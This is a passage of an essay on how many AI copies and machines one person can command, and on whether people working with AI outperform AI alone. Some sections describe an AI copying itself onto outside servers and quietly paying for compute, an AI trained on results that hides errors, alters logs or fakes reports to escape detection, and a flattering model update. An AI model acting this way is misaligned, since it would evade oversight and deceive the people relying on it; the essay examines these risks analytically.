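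Robin Hanson, who later wrote *The Age of Em*, disagreed in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that in both nature and business, shared values hold small groups together much better than large ones. AI copies also don't evolve by themselves, since developers and customers decide which models run. And copies with the same weights can still be on opposite sides. AlphaZero trained for nine hours by playing against copies of itself, and today one copy of a model can bargain for a buyer while another bargains for the seller.

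An owner can instruct copies to work against each other, but every copy still has the tendencies that training gave the model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different base models. A tendency can therefore pass between closely related models through data that looks harmless to a person checking it. This is much weaker than a shared plan, but an owner who gives copies separate jobs still can't assume they will act independently.

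### Duplicated work and shared mistakes

Having many identical workers is also a weakness. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents did well while there were many separate faults to fix. But compiling Linux, an operating system, was a single large task. Each agent ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' work, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle random parts of Linux, which gave each agent different faults to fix. The agents eventually produced a working compiler of 100,000 lines for about $20,000.

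Trammell notes that two research teams that make the same discovery have made it only once, whereas two factories make twice as many robots as one. Some work also has to happen in order. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next. Trammell concludes that only so many researchers can work usefully at once, and that the limit depends on the tools for dividing the work and combining the results. Better tools, such as software for coordinating teams of agents, raise the limit. It will hardly matter if the tools improve as fast as the number of copies grows, but if they improve more slowly, many of the hundreds of millions of possible copies will add little to research.

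Trammell's case is theoretical, but experiments support it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of teams in 180 combinations of model, team and task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than one agent. On a planning task in which each step affected the next, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower than one agent. *CooperBench* (2026) gave pairs of agents two related programming jobs, and the pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent that did both. These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones probably coordinate better, but they will still gain little from working in teams on a job that must be done one step at a time.

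Checking is another matter. A second doctor's opinion is valuable because the second doctor makes different mistakes. If n copies all judge the same question, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then averaging their judgments is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration, 950 copies are worth 3.3 independent judges, and no number of copies is ever worth more than 3.4. The 950 agents in the DNA search avoided this problem because they divided the sequences among them. Had they all voted on whether one sequence was interesting, most of them would have been superfluous.

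Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, when two models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. So if two models pass over the consultant's invoices in the investigator's letters, that is only weak evidence that the invoices are legitimate.

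An AI manager made from the same model as its workers can share their faults. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let a Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office, where it gave too many discounts. They later added a second Claude agent as chief executive to impose discipline. According to their December 2025 account, the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The trial was tiny and used older models, but it shows a difficulty for Patel's automated firm, in which a copied executive would review the work of other copies.

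Trammell makes the same point about research, suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects this lack of variety to become less of a problem, because developers can alter a neural network far more freely than a brain and could eventually build teams with more varied ways of thinking than any human group.

Copies of an AI can all go wrong at once. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users and agree with nearly anything they said. The change reached users around the world, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. A company's ten thousand human advisers would never all become flatterers in the same week, but if they did, the company could not correct them all by the following week.

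### Who commands the copies

Copies differ from cheap human staff, who can limit what their employer does by refusing an order, reporting a crime, resigning or starting a rival firm. Trammell observes that AI models will presumably not be tempted to leave a laboratory and set up a competitor. He counts this as an advantage for technological progress, and it is also an advantage for the owner. When the owner of the supermarket chain replaces a thousand managers with copies, she gets their work without employing a thousand people who could refuse her orders.

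The owner of the copies gains command over a large amount of work but doesn't become more able. After the DNA search, Anthropic's scientists could read a sequence no faster than before. They would keep their command over the agents' work only as long as they could use the weights and the compute. If they lost access, each would be back to the pace of one biologist.

Often a developer has the weights, another company owns the data centre, and a customer rents a few sessions. The copies work for the customer only as long as the other two allow it. Publishing the weights removes the developer's veto, but someone who downloads Kimi K2.6 onto a laptop still cannot run even one copy at a useful speed. N in the formula is very small for such a person, and compute is distributed very unequally.

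Developers also get copies before their customers do. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each able to work on its own task at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. A company like Anthropic, which Amodei runs, could have millions of copies working for it on the day training ended.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told the podcast host Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest models, "basically 10 minds" will decide almost everything. When asked who chooses those minds' values, he said that for now nobody does, because researchers don't yet know how to give AI systems the values their makers intend. An owner's power grows with the number of copies only if the copies do what the owner wants. If their aims were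 mistaken, every copy would share the same mistake.

Possession of the weights is not secure either. Kokotajlo says that security experts at major AI companies have told him the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated their firms and could take what it wanted. Karnofsky worried about an AI system copying itself onto outside servers. He accepted that people could make things harder for the AI by finding those servers and switching them off, but he thought a large population of copies would find a way to protect itself. Stolen weights still need chips to run, however. A thief with 1,000 chips could run far fewer copies than an owner with a million, and would have to get more compute without anyone noticing. Karnofsky suggested that the first few copies could earn money and recruit people to rent servers for them, which on paper would look like any other customer renting compute.

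## How many machines one person can control

AI copies on rented servers can write letters and place orders, but they can't pick up a box. Machines extended people's physical abilities long before there were computers. A crane driver can lift ten tonnes to the top of a tower block, and two pilots can fly 300 passengers across an ocean. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg by steering a robot's arms over a fibre-optic link, with a delay of about 155 milliseconds.

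An AI system has no physical strength of its own. It needs a crane to lift heavy loads just as a human driver does, and it also needs someone to connect the crane's motors to a computer and let it send them commands. For a single machine, then, the claim that humans and AI can use the same advantages is well supported, and people even start ahead. The comparison changes with many machines, because one person has to divide their attention among them.

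### Fan-out

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of robots one person can run at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it in 2003 as a way to judge how much attention a robot demands. A year later Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the equation

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

One person can control roughly as many robots as the activity time divided by the interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot does useful work after a command, and interaction time is how long the person spends on it each time. If a robot works unattended for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can run about ten. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military robot swarms, adds the interaction time to the activity time before dividing, which gives 11,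 because ten robots can work while the person attends to the eleventh. The paper cites earlier findings that an operator can command eight to twelve robots.

A person can drive only one car at a time, because a car needs steering nearly all the time it moves. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months, so one person can control a very large number of them.

Shorter interventions let one person control more robots, but only up to a point. Olsen and Wood divide an intervention into choosing which robot to look at, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. A better control panel speeds up the last part, but the first two take longer as the fleet grows. In pilot tests for *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. A manual takeover lasted about 38 seconds,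 including five to understand the situation. If every intervention took that long, one person could run about seven drones.

Larger gains come from robots that need less help. Olsen and Wood gave each participant 18 robots to find ten targets in a simulated maze, with cash prizes for the fastest participants. The robots all had the same controls and differed only in how they dealt with obstacles.

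| Robot | What it does at an obstacle | Fan-out in a crowded maze | Fan-out in a more open maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bouncing | Bounces off and tries again to get closer to its goal | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Planning | Detects nearby obstacles and plans a way round them | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Olsen and Wood calculated from the other measurements that each intervention took about the same effort for all three types of robot. Players could run more of the planning robots because those robots made more of the decisions.

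Speed had the opposite effect. When the simple robots moved three times as fast, they reached their next obstacle sooner, and their fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so players couldn't keep even one of them going all the time. People who want many fast machines therefore have to leave even more of the decisions to the machines.

Suppose someone wants to run a thousand machines and needs ten seconds for each intervention. Each machine then has to work alone for about 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, between interventions. If it makes one choice a second, it makes about 10,000 choices for every one the person makes for it. The person can therefore have only delegated access to the machines, not the tool access a driver has to a car.

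The number of machines a person can control also depends on how well they judge what the machines can do. Olsen and Wood noticed that players often redirected robots early because they didn't trust them to solve small problems. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separated how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. It found that the robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and that actual fan-out falls further below this limit as the operator's estimate gets worse. For example, if a robot can work alone for ten minutes but its operator checks it every five, the operator can run only about five robots. If the operator leaves it for twenty minutes, it will be stuck for ten of them.

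### Taxis, warehouses and drones

Driverless taxis have some of the highest published ratios of machines to people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. The assistants respond to requests for help rather than watching the cars, and the driving system may reject their advice. Waymo's letter to the US senator Edward Markey adds that a car usually resolves the problem itself before anyone answers. In other letters to Markey, Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, wrote that its staff cannot steer or brake a truck remotely, and Tesla wrote that it allows remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

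The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates that there are now only six vehicles per remote worker and expects 26 by 2035 (Wong, *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*). Part of the difference from Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per assistant may come from whether the count includes all workers employed or only those on duty. Filling one seat around the clock takes about four full-time workers, so Waymo's ratio would be about ten cars per assistant employed.

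Outsiders can't work out the fan-out of these fleets because the companies won't disclose the activity time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies Markey asked refused to say how often their cars get human help. It also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. So the assistant's advice sometimes matters a good deal, even if the car makes the final decision.

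The formula also uses averages, which don't account for many machines needing help at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day but sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, some cars waited in the road for answers, and Waymo suspended the service.

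A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If each of 3,000 cars needs 30 seconds of help per hour, the requests keep 25 people busy, so a staff of 70 can easily cope. But if a thousand cars ask in the same minute, the last one waits about seven minutes. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, also published the observation that stalled cars were blocking one another. An assistant who deals with each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

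Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This should shorten the queue for human help next time, because the cars will send fewer requests.

Hardly anyone in a warehouse steers a robot. Software plans the robots' routes, and one program can direct a whole building's traffic. People pack, make repairs and handle whatever the robots drop or can't grip. When Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, it still had more employees than robots, about 1.5 million including office staff.

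Drones in the war in Ukraine still need many more people per machine than taxis do. In spring 2026, one pilot controlled one interceptor drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $1,200 drone is getting an upgrade*. Software for flying drones in groups had already reduced the crews for some missions, and Defense One (2025) reported that a system from the Ukrainian company Swarmer cut the crew from nine people to three. An officer told the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor that his unit usually flew three drones this way, which is still one person per drone. Other units had used up to eight drones, and Swarmer had tested 25.

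The ratios have since improved. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a unit in which one pilot controls five bomber drones because Ukraine is short of soldiers. In November, *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) described a similar system for cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that keep the drones apart, and the operator flies by hand only in the last minutes. The drones take off one after another, so they presumably need the operator at different times. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

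The word "swarm" makes these groups of drones sound more independent than they are. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence institute RUSI, prefers the term "Single Operator, Multi-Platform". It notes that drones that react together to new situations have not yet been used to a meaningful extent on Ukraine's battlefields.

### An AI system as the controller

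An AI system doesn't have to divide its attention in this way, because an operator can give every machine its own copy. Each of Waymo's 3,000 cars carries a computer that runs the same driving software, so adding a car doesn't require another human driver. The size of the fleet depends on how many cars and computers Waymo can buy and keep running. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas.

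A controller inside the machine also avoids network delays. At the companies Markey asked, the average one-way delay for remote assistants ranges from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. A car going 100 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres in the time it takes to send a picture to an assistant abroad and receive an answer, not counting the assistant's thinking time. That delay is acceptable for advice about a closed road but far too long for avoiding a child who runs into the street.

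Large language models also take time to respond. At 60 tokens a second, a model needs half a second to write a 30-token command, and much longer if it reasons first. Developers therefore often let a large model choose the next task while a smaller, faster program controls the motors.

General-purpose models have had much less success with robots than specialised driving systems have with cars. In late 2025 Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, in which language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through office errands such as delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, while people steering the same robot averaged 95%. The models particularly struggled to plan movements through space and to notice what the people around them needed. The gap was very wide for such a simple machine, though it has probably narrowed because language models have improved a great deal since then.

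Models were already better at helping people set robots up. In Project Fetch, also from late 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees with no background in robotics to program a robot dog. The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the team without it finished six. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks both completed. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and reading its sensors. An AI system still needs a person to connect it to a robot, but that person may soon need very little skill.

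Identical controllers can also fail together, as identical advisers can. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A hundred human drivers would not have stopped at once unless they had agreed to.

### People who could refuse

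Drivers can strike, and the possibility of a strike has often limited what rulers can do. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, a general strike shut down transport and electricity, and he gave up within five days. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused and the coup collapsed.

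Refusing an order doesn't always prevent it from being carried out. When General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese government imprisoned him and found other commanders who obeyed. Even so, a ruler who needs thousands of people has to keep most of them willing, which rules out some orders. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) makes the related point that companies can do far more than individuals, but human abilities still limit them and human values still guide them in ways that would not hold for a company without people.

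Machines with a high fan-out weaken this check. If a ruler wants armed patrols in 1,000 streets and each machine needs its own operator, 1,000 people have to go along with it. At Waymo's ratio of 43 to one, about 24 would be enough. The ruler could choose those 24 for their loyalty, pay them well and watch them closely. Secrets also become easier to keep. If each of n people independently has a chance q of exposing an illegal plan, the chance that nobody does is

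(1 − q)^n

If each member independently had a 1% chance of revealing the secret, a group of 24 would have a 79% chance of keeping it, and a group of 1,000 would have about a 0.004% chance.

The operators may also be far from the people their machines affect. The KGB officers in Moscow could see the crowd around the parliament, but about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. A government could use the same arrangement to hire operators with no friends or relatives in the streets their machines patrol.

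No army is close to running on a few dozen people. The nearest example in published reporting is Ukraine's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. According to the headline of *Сили безпілотних систем*, a Ukrainian-language report by Radio Svoboda, the branch has 2.5% of the country's military personnel and makes 35% of hits on enemy targets, 14 times its share of the headcount. But it relies on the other 97.5%, who hold the ground, drive the lorries and guard the drones' launch sites.

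Those who doubt that the check will disappear point to this other work. Driverless taxis still need people to clean them, repair them and rescue them when they get stuck. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes a George Washington University model in which switching from ordinary taxis to driverless ones removes 57 to 76% of frontline jobs, leaving 240 to 430 of every thousand. A force of military robots would probably need to keep a larger share of its workers, because it would come under fire. It would also depend on factories for batteries, motors and chips, many of them in other countries whose governments could stop the supply.

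Law is another restraint. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles after the Wuhan failure, so one malfunction in one city held back the whole industry. The law could do this because the state was stronger than the taxi companies. But if the people giving illegal orders already control the state's machines, a court ruling against them has effect only if police officers are willing and able to enforce it.

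Maintenance and supply workers can refuse too, but their refusal takes longer to have an effect than a soldier's, because machines that are already working keep running. People who charge or load the machines every day have more leverage, until other machines take over those jobs as well. Suppose each machine needs a mechanic once a month, with the dates spread evenly, and every mechanic goes on strike. After five days, the time it took to bring down Kapp, five-sixths of the machines would still be running.

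## People working with AI compared with AI working alone

A company under attack by a hostile AI system would defend itself with AI systems of its own, perhaps with the same skills and running on the same kind of chip. The strongest version of the symmetry claim therefore compares an advanced AI with a person who also has AI. It holds that the slowness of human brains matters little if people can direct fast machines. This argument works only if a person with AI does about as well as AI alone, and if the AI does what the person wants.

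### The case for the person with AI

Writing for AI Impacts in 2022, Katja Grace pointed out that human-level ability keeps rising because people keep getting better tools. An AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who could use an image generator. If every new ability also reaches people as a tool, agents might never get far ahead of them on important tasks. She argued that a smaller gap would make any loss of control slower and leave more time to respond, for example by subsidising human involvement, but she did not conclude that people would stay in the lead.

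She still thought agents had three advantages over tools. Some abilities might be available only in agents, if training a capable enough system always produced an agent. An agent that does a whole job can fit each part to the final goal, while a tool that does one part may not have been given the goal. And people use an ability in their own minds more smoothly than a separate tool, as when they do arithmetic in their heads rather than on a calculator.

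People have not lacked AI tools so far, because a company that sells an agent can also sell the same model as an assistant that waits for each question. An agent given the final goal has a more lasting advantage over a person using a tool for one step. Someone who asks a tool to shorten a contract may get back a version without the clause that the next negotiation depends on. They can avoid this by explaining the negotiation first, but then they have to work out what information the tool needs, and explaining it may take longer than shortening the contract.

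Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people got their power from technology, not from their biology. The human brain has hardly changed since the Stone Age, while human power has grown enormously. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025).

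Radiology is one of their examples. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan showed a forecast that the profession would grow for decades, although he knew of no skill at which radiologists do better than AI. The journalist Derek Thompson reported in 2026 that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising. This is good evidence that a profession can survive losing its advantage over machines. It is weaker evidence that radiologists improve the diagnosis, since hospitals might keep them because patients or insurers want a doctor to be responsible, or because the law requires it.

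In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that the essay's comparison with "people acting with the help of AI" is true by construction. Every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the person who has it, so the person can never fall behind. By that reasoning, a passenger asleep in a driverless taxi is as good a driver as the taxi. The objection seems right. AI systems can use tools too, so showing that a person working with AI is a special combination requires showing that the person contributes something.

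In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman imagine a contest between two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. They expect AI to be far better than people at work that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a program or the design of a bridge. But they think AI would have little advantage in setting a company's strategy, because nobody can tell whether a strategy was good until it has run for years. They therefore think the first firm would lose almost nothing by having a person in charge.

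Barak and Edelman also distinguish an AI adviser from an AI chief executive. An adviser might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a person can follow the reasoning and decide whether to do it. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy the way a chess program sacrifices its queen, with no explanation beyond a vast tree of possible moves and replies. The company's board would have to follow the strategy for years without understanding it. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, because the real world is too unpredictable.

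### How chess teams lost their edge

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. World champion Garry Kasparov defeated IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 but lost the rematch in 1997. In 1998 he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw. Topalov's computer caught tactical mistakes that Kasparov would otherwise have punished.

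For some years, humans and computers played chess better together than either did alone. Human-computer teams consistently beat chess programs in the 1990s and 2000s, according to Barak and Edelman. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers. The amateurs were weaker players than the grandmasters but better at directing their programs' analysis.

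Then the programs improved until the person had nothing to add. oliviahelens dates this to around 2013, though Kasparov was still defending the teams in 2017. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero's release, and presume that the human would now be unnecessary.

A little arithmetic shows how a helpful partner can become a harmful one without getting any worse. Let m be the share of decisions that the machine gets right by itself, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that the person overrules by mistake. The team is then right in

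m + c(1 − m) − wm

of all cases. Suppose the person corrects a quarter of the errors and wrongly overrules 2% of the correct decisions. With a machine that is right 80% of the time, the team reaches 83.4%. With a machine that is right 99% of the time, the team falls to 97.3%, because there are hardly any errors left to correct and many more good decisions to spoil. The person stops being useful once the machine is right about 93% of the time. From then on, the best policy is never to overrule it, which makes the team exactly as good as the machine.

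Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for chess, where they say the person "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". They attribute this to speed and other limits on human computation, but Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess. He argues that performance is limited by the task itself in writing and by existing knowledge in medical research.

oliviahelens replies with tasks where speed wasn't the obstacle. People's methods for predicting the shapes of proteins had stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years. These are strong counterexamples to the idea that AI wins only by being quick. But they don't all make the person useless, because a mathematician can still check a proof that they could never have found.

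### What experiments with mixed teams found

The largest review of experiments on teams of people and AI is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They registered their plan in advance and collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 separate results. They included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone.

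On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The effect size was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), measured as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that about 41% of the combination's scores would be above the better partner's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

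The average hides a pattern that fits the chess history. Adding the AI usually helped where people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually did harm where the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) highlights an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. People who could see the AI's answer and made the final decision were right 69% of the time, so they introduced more errors than they corrected.

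MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports that combinations of people and AI did better in creative work than in decisions. A person writing with an AI can keep the good paragraphs and rewrite the others, while someone making a yes-or-no decision can only accept or overrule the AI's answer.

The review is now mainly of historical interest, because most of its experiments used AI built for a single task and it stops only months after the release of ChatGPT. Its comparison is also strict, since a firm that doesn't know in advance whether the person or the AI is better can't simply choose the better one. And a small loss in accuracy might be acceptable if it keeps a person in charge. But if people help mainly where they are better than the AI, they will help with fewer tasks as AI improves.

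In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors difficult decisions about treatment. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with their usual sources. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so adding a doctor did not measurably improve on the AI's own performance.

Members of the public did much worse with AI models than the models did alone. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave descriptions of medical problems to 1,298 people in Britain. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some of the people using the models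 left out important symptoms, and others were given the right suggestion but chose a wrong one.

Everyone in the second experiment had access to the AI's medical knowledge, but their answers reflected little of it. Newer models ask more questions and would probably close much of this gap. They would do so by taking over decisions about what matters, which moves the person from tool access toward delegated access.

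### Judgment about the distant future

Barak and Edelman could accept all of this. Their claim concerns long-range strategy, and most of these experiments asked for a decision on the spot. The idea behind it is easiest to see in the weather. If a small error in today's measurements doubles every d days, a forecaster whose measurements are k times more accurate can see only

d × log₂ k

days further ahead. With errors that double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate gain the forecaster about 20 days. Barak and Edelman don't claim that companies and countries are chaotic in the strict sense, but they expect the same pattern. Beyond some point, even a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

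They support this with the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Those who became doctors had scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, while those who became chief executives of large companies had scored only 0.85 above, although they earned three times as much. This is weak evidence, because boards also choose executives for their experience, contacts and manner, which lowers the average score even if intelligence helps at every level. And the data cover only people, so they can't show what a mind far outside the human range could do.

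A firm can outgrow its rivals over a decade without being able to forecast that far ahead. If two firms start out the same size, and one makes monthly decisions good enough to grow 1% a month faster, it will be 3.3 times as large as the other after ten years. So an AI that is better only at short-range decisions could still win in the long run, as long as its gains accumulate. A human chief executive can use an AI to make the same monthly decisions, but then most of the firm's success comes from the AI's decisions.

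Forecasting is a more direct test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting political events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams. They think chance decides much of what happens, and that people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted.

oliviahelens replied in 2026 that events were already proving the prediction wrong, and cited figures from the Forecasting Research Institute. Language models had passed the median forecaster from the general public and trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%, or roughly a year of progress at recent rates. The institute's projection had them drawing level by the middle of 2027. These figures don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny only that AI will do much better than trained people.

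The disagreement is about what happens once models match the best people. The models' progress should level off there if people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, but if the limit is far away, the models should keep improving and surpass them. A straight-line projection can't show which will happen, because it assumes that progress doesn't slow down. oliviahelens doubts that people understand the world well enough to tell how much of it is chance.

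Even models that were no better than people on any single question would have the advantage of being able to answer far more questions. Ten professional forecasters can consider a few questions carefully in a day, while an operator can run enough copies of a model to answer ten thousand. A government that wanted forecasts for every district of every country would have to rely on the models. But forecasting an election is much simpler than running a company, where a chief executive has to combine many such judgments into one strategy and may wait years to learn whether it was right.

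### Research tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often AI agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without help. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

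The two lower figures show that people still add a great deal, because someone has to notice the failures and finish the work. The agents did badly at a kind of engineering where tests can show whether the code works, and well at watching for signs of trouble, which doesn't fit a simple division in which AI does the engineering and people do the judging. All the tasks were short, however, so they can't show whether the agents could complete a year-long project.

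Delegating a task saves time only if checking the result is quick enough. Suppose a person needs t hours to do the task and k hours to check it, and the agent succeeds in a share s of cases. Someone who delegates always spends k hours checking and, when the agent has failed, another t hours doing the task. This is quicker than doing everything oneself if

k < s × t

At the overall success rate of 46%, delegating a three-hour task to an agent saves a person time on average only if checking the work takes less than 83 minutes. The limit is 142 minutes for monitoring tasks and 45 minutes for tasks on the code that serves models. These limits assume that the check always finds the failure. Many failures are obvious, as when the program doesn't run, but an agent can produce work that passes the check and is still wrong.

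### How short tasks could lead to long-term aims

Barak and Edelman expect developers to train AI mostly on short tasks, partly because training on long ones is so hard. If an AI gets a reward only at the end of H steps, and each step has a chance p of leading to a dead end, it gets a useful result from a share

(1 − p)^H

of its attempts. With a 1% chance at each step, 37% of attempts at a 100-step task succeed, but only about 1 in 23,000 at a 1,000-step task. They argue that an AI trained on short tasks will have short-term goals. A programming AI that earned a separate reward for each task would have no reason to write a faulty test today so that it could pass more easily tomorrow. People could then use a large number of such systems without worrying that any of them was planning to take power.

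Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, replied in a comment, *Mechanism 1*, that training on short tasks could still produce long-term aims. In his example, a firm training an AI to write good code could have people read the code and the AI's explanation of it, or run the code and see what users say in the first hour. The firm usually learns more by running the code, so competition pushes firms toward judging by results. But an AI trained on results learns whatever produces good-looking results, which may include hiding errors, altering logs or faking users' reports.

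Suppose the business finds out weeks later that the AI has been altering the logs. It could add the case to the training data as an example of what not to do. Christiano points out that this could teach the AI never to tamper with the evidence, or only never to tamper in a way that anyone would discover later. An AI that learned the second lesson would have to choose its actions based on what might happen weeks after its task ends, so the business would have trained it to plan ahead to avoid detection when it wanted a short-term worker.

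He adds that selection alone could cause this. Out of a hundred versions of a model, 95 might care only about the task in front of them and cheat when they can, while five have long-term aims and behave well for now. If each round of training removes half of the remaining cheaters, about three will be left after five rounds, and the five with long-term aims will be the majority.

Christiano guessed there was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. Someone in the discussion answered that firms would have a strong incentive to prevent it, since an AI that fakes its results harms the firm using it, much as a dishonest accountant would. Another participant thought firms would choose the quick fix each time because it solves the immediate problem, as doctors once overprescribed antibiotics. Both views seem plausible. A firm will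 act against tampering that costs it money, but the tampering that remains after several rounds of quick fixes is the kind it hasn't noticed.

Researchers have since tried to remove the incentive. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner described a training method called MONA, in which an overseer rates each step by how useful it looks for the long run, and the AI earns nothing from how things later turn out. The AI therefore gains nothing from a multi-step scheme, such as tampering with its own reward signal and then collecting the reward. Lindner acknowledges that it can still try to win approval by bad means within one step. Developers who use MONA also give up the information that comes from real results, which Christiano expected competitive firms to avoid doing.

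### Whether agents do what their owners want

A person using AI gains its abilities only to the extent that the AI uses them as instructed. In Barak and Edelman's example, a human chief executive with better judgment could still lose to the all-AI firm if the executive's own AI engineers were quietly cutting corners.

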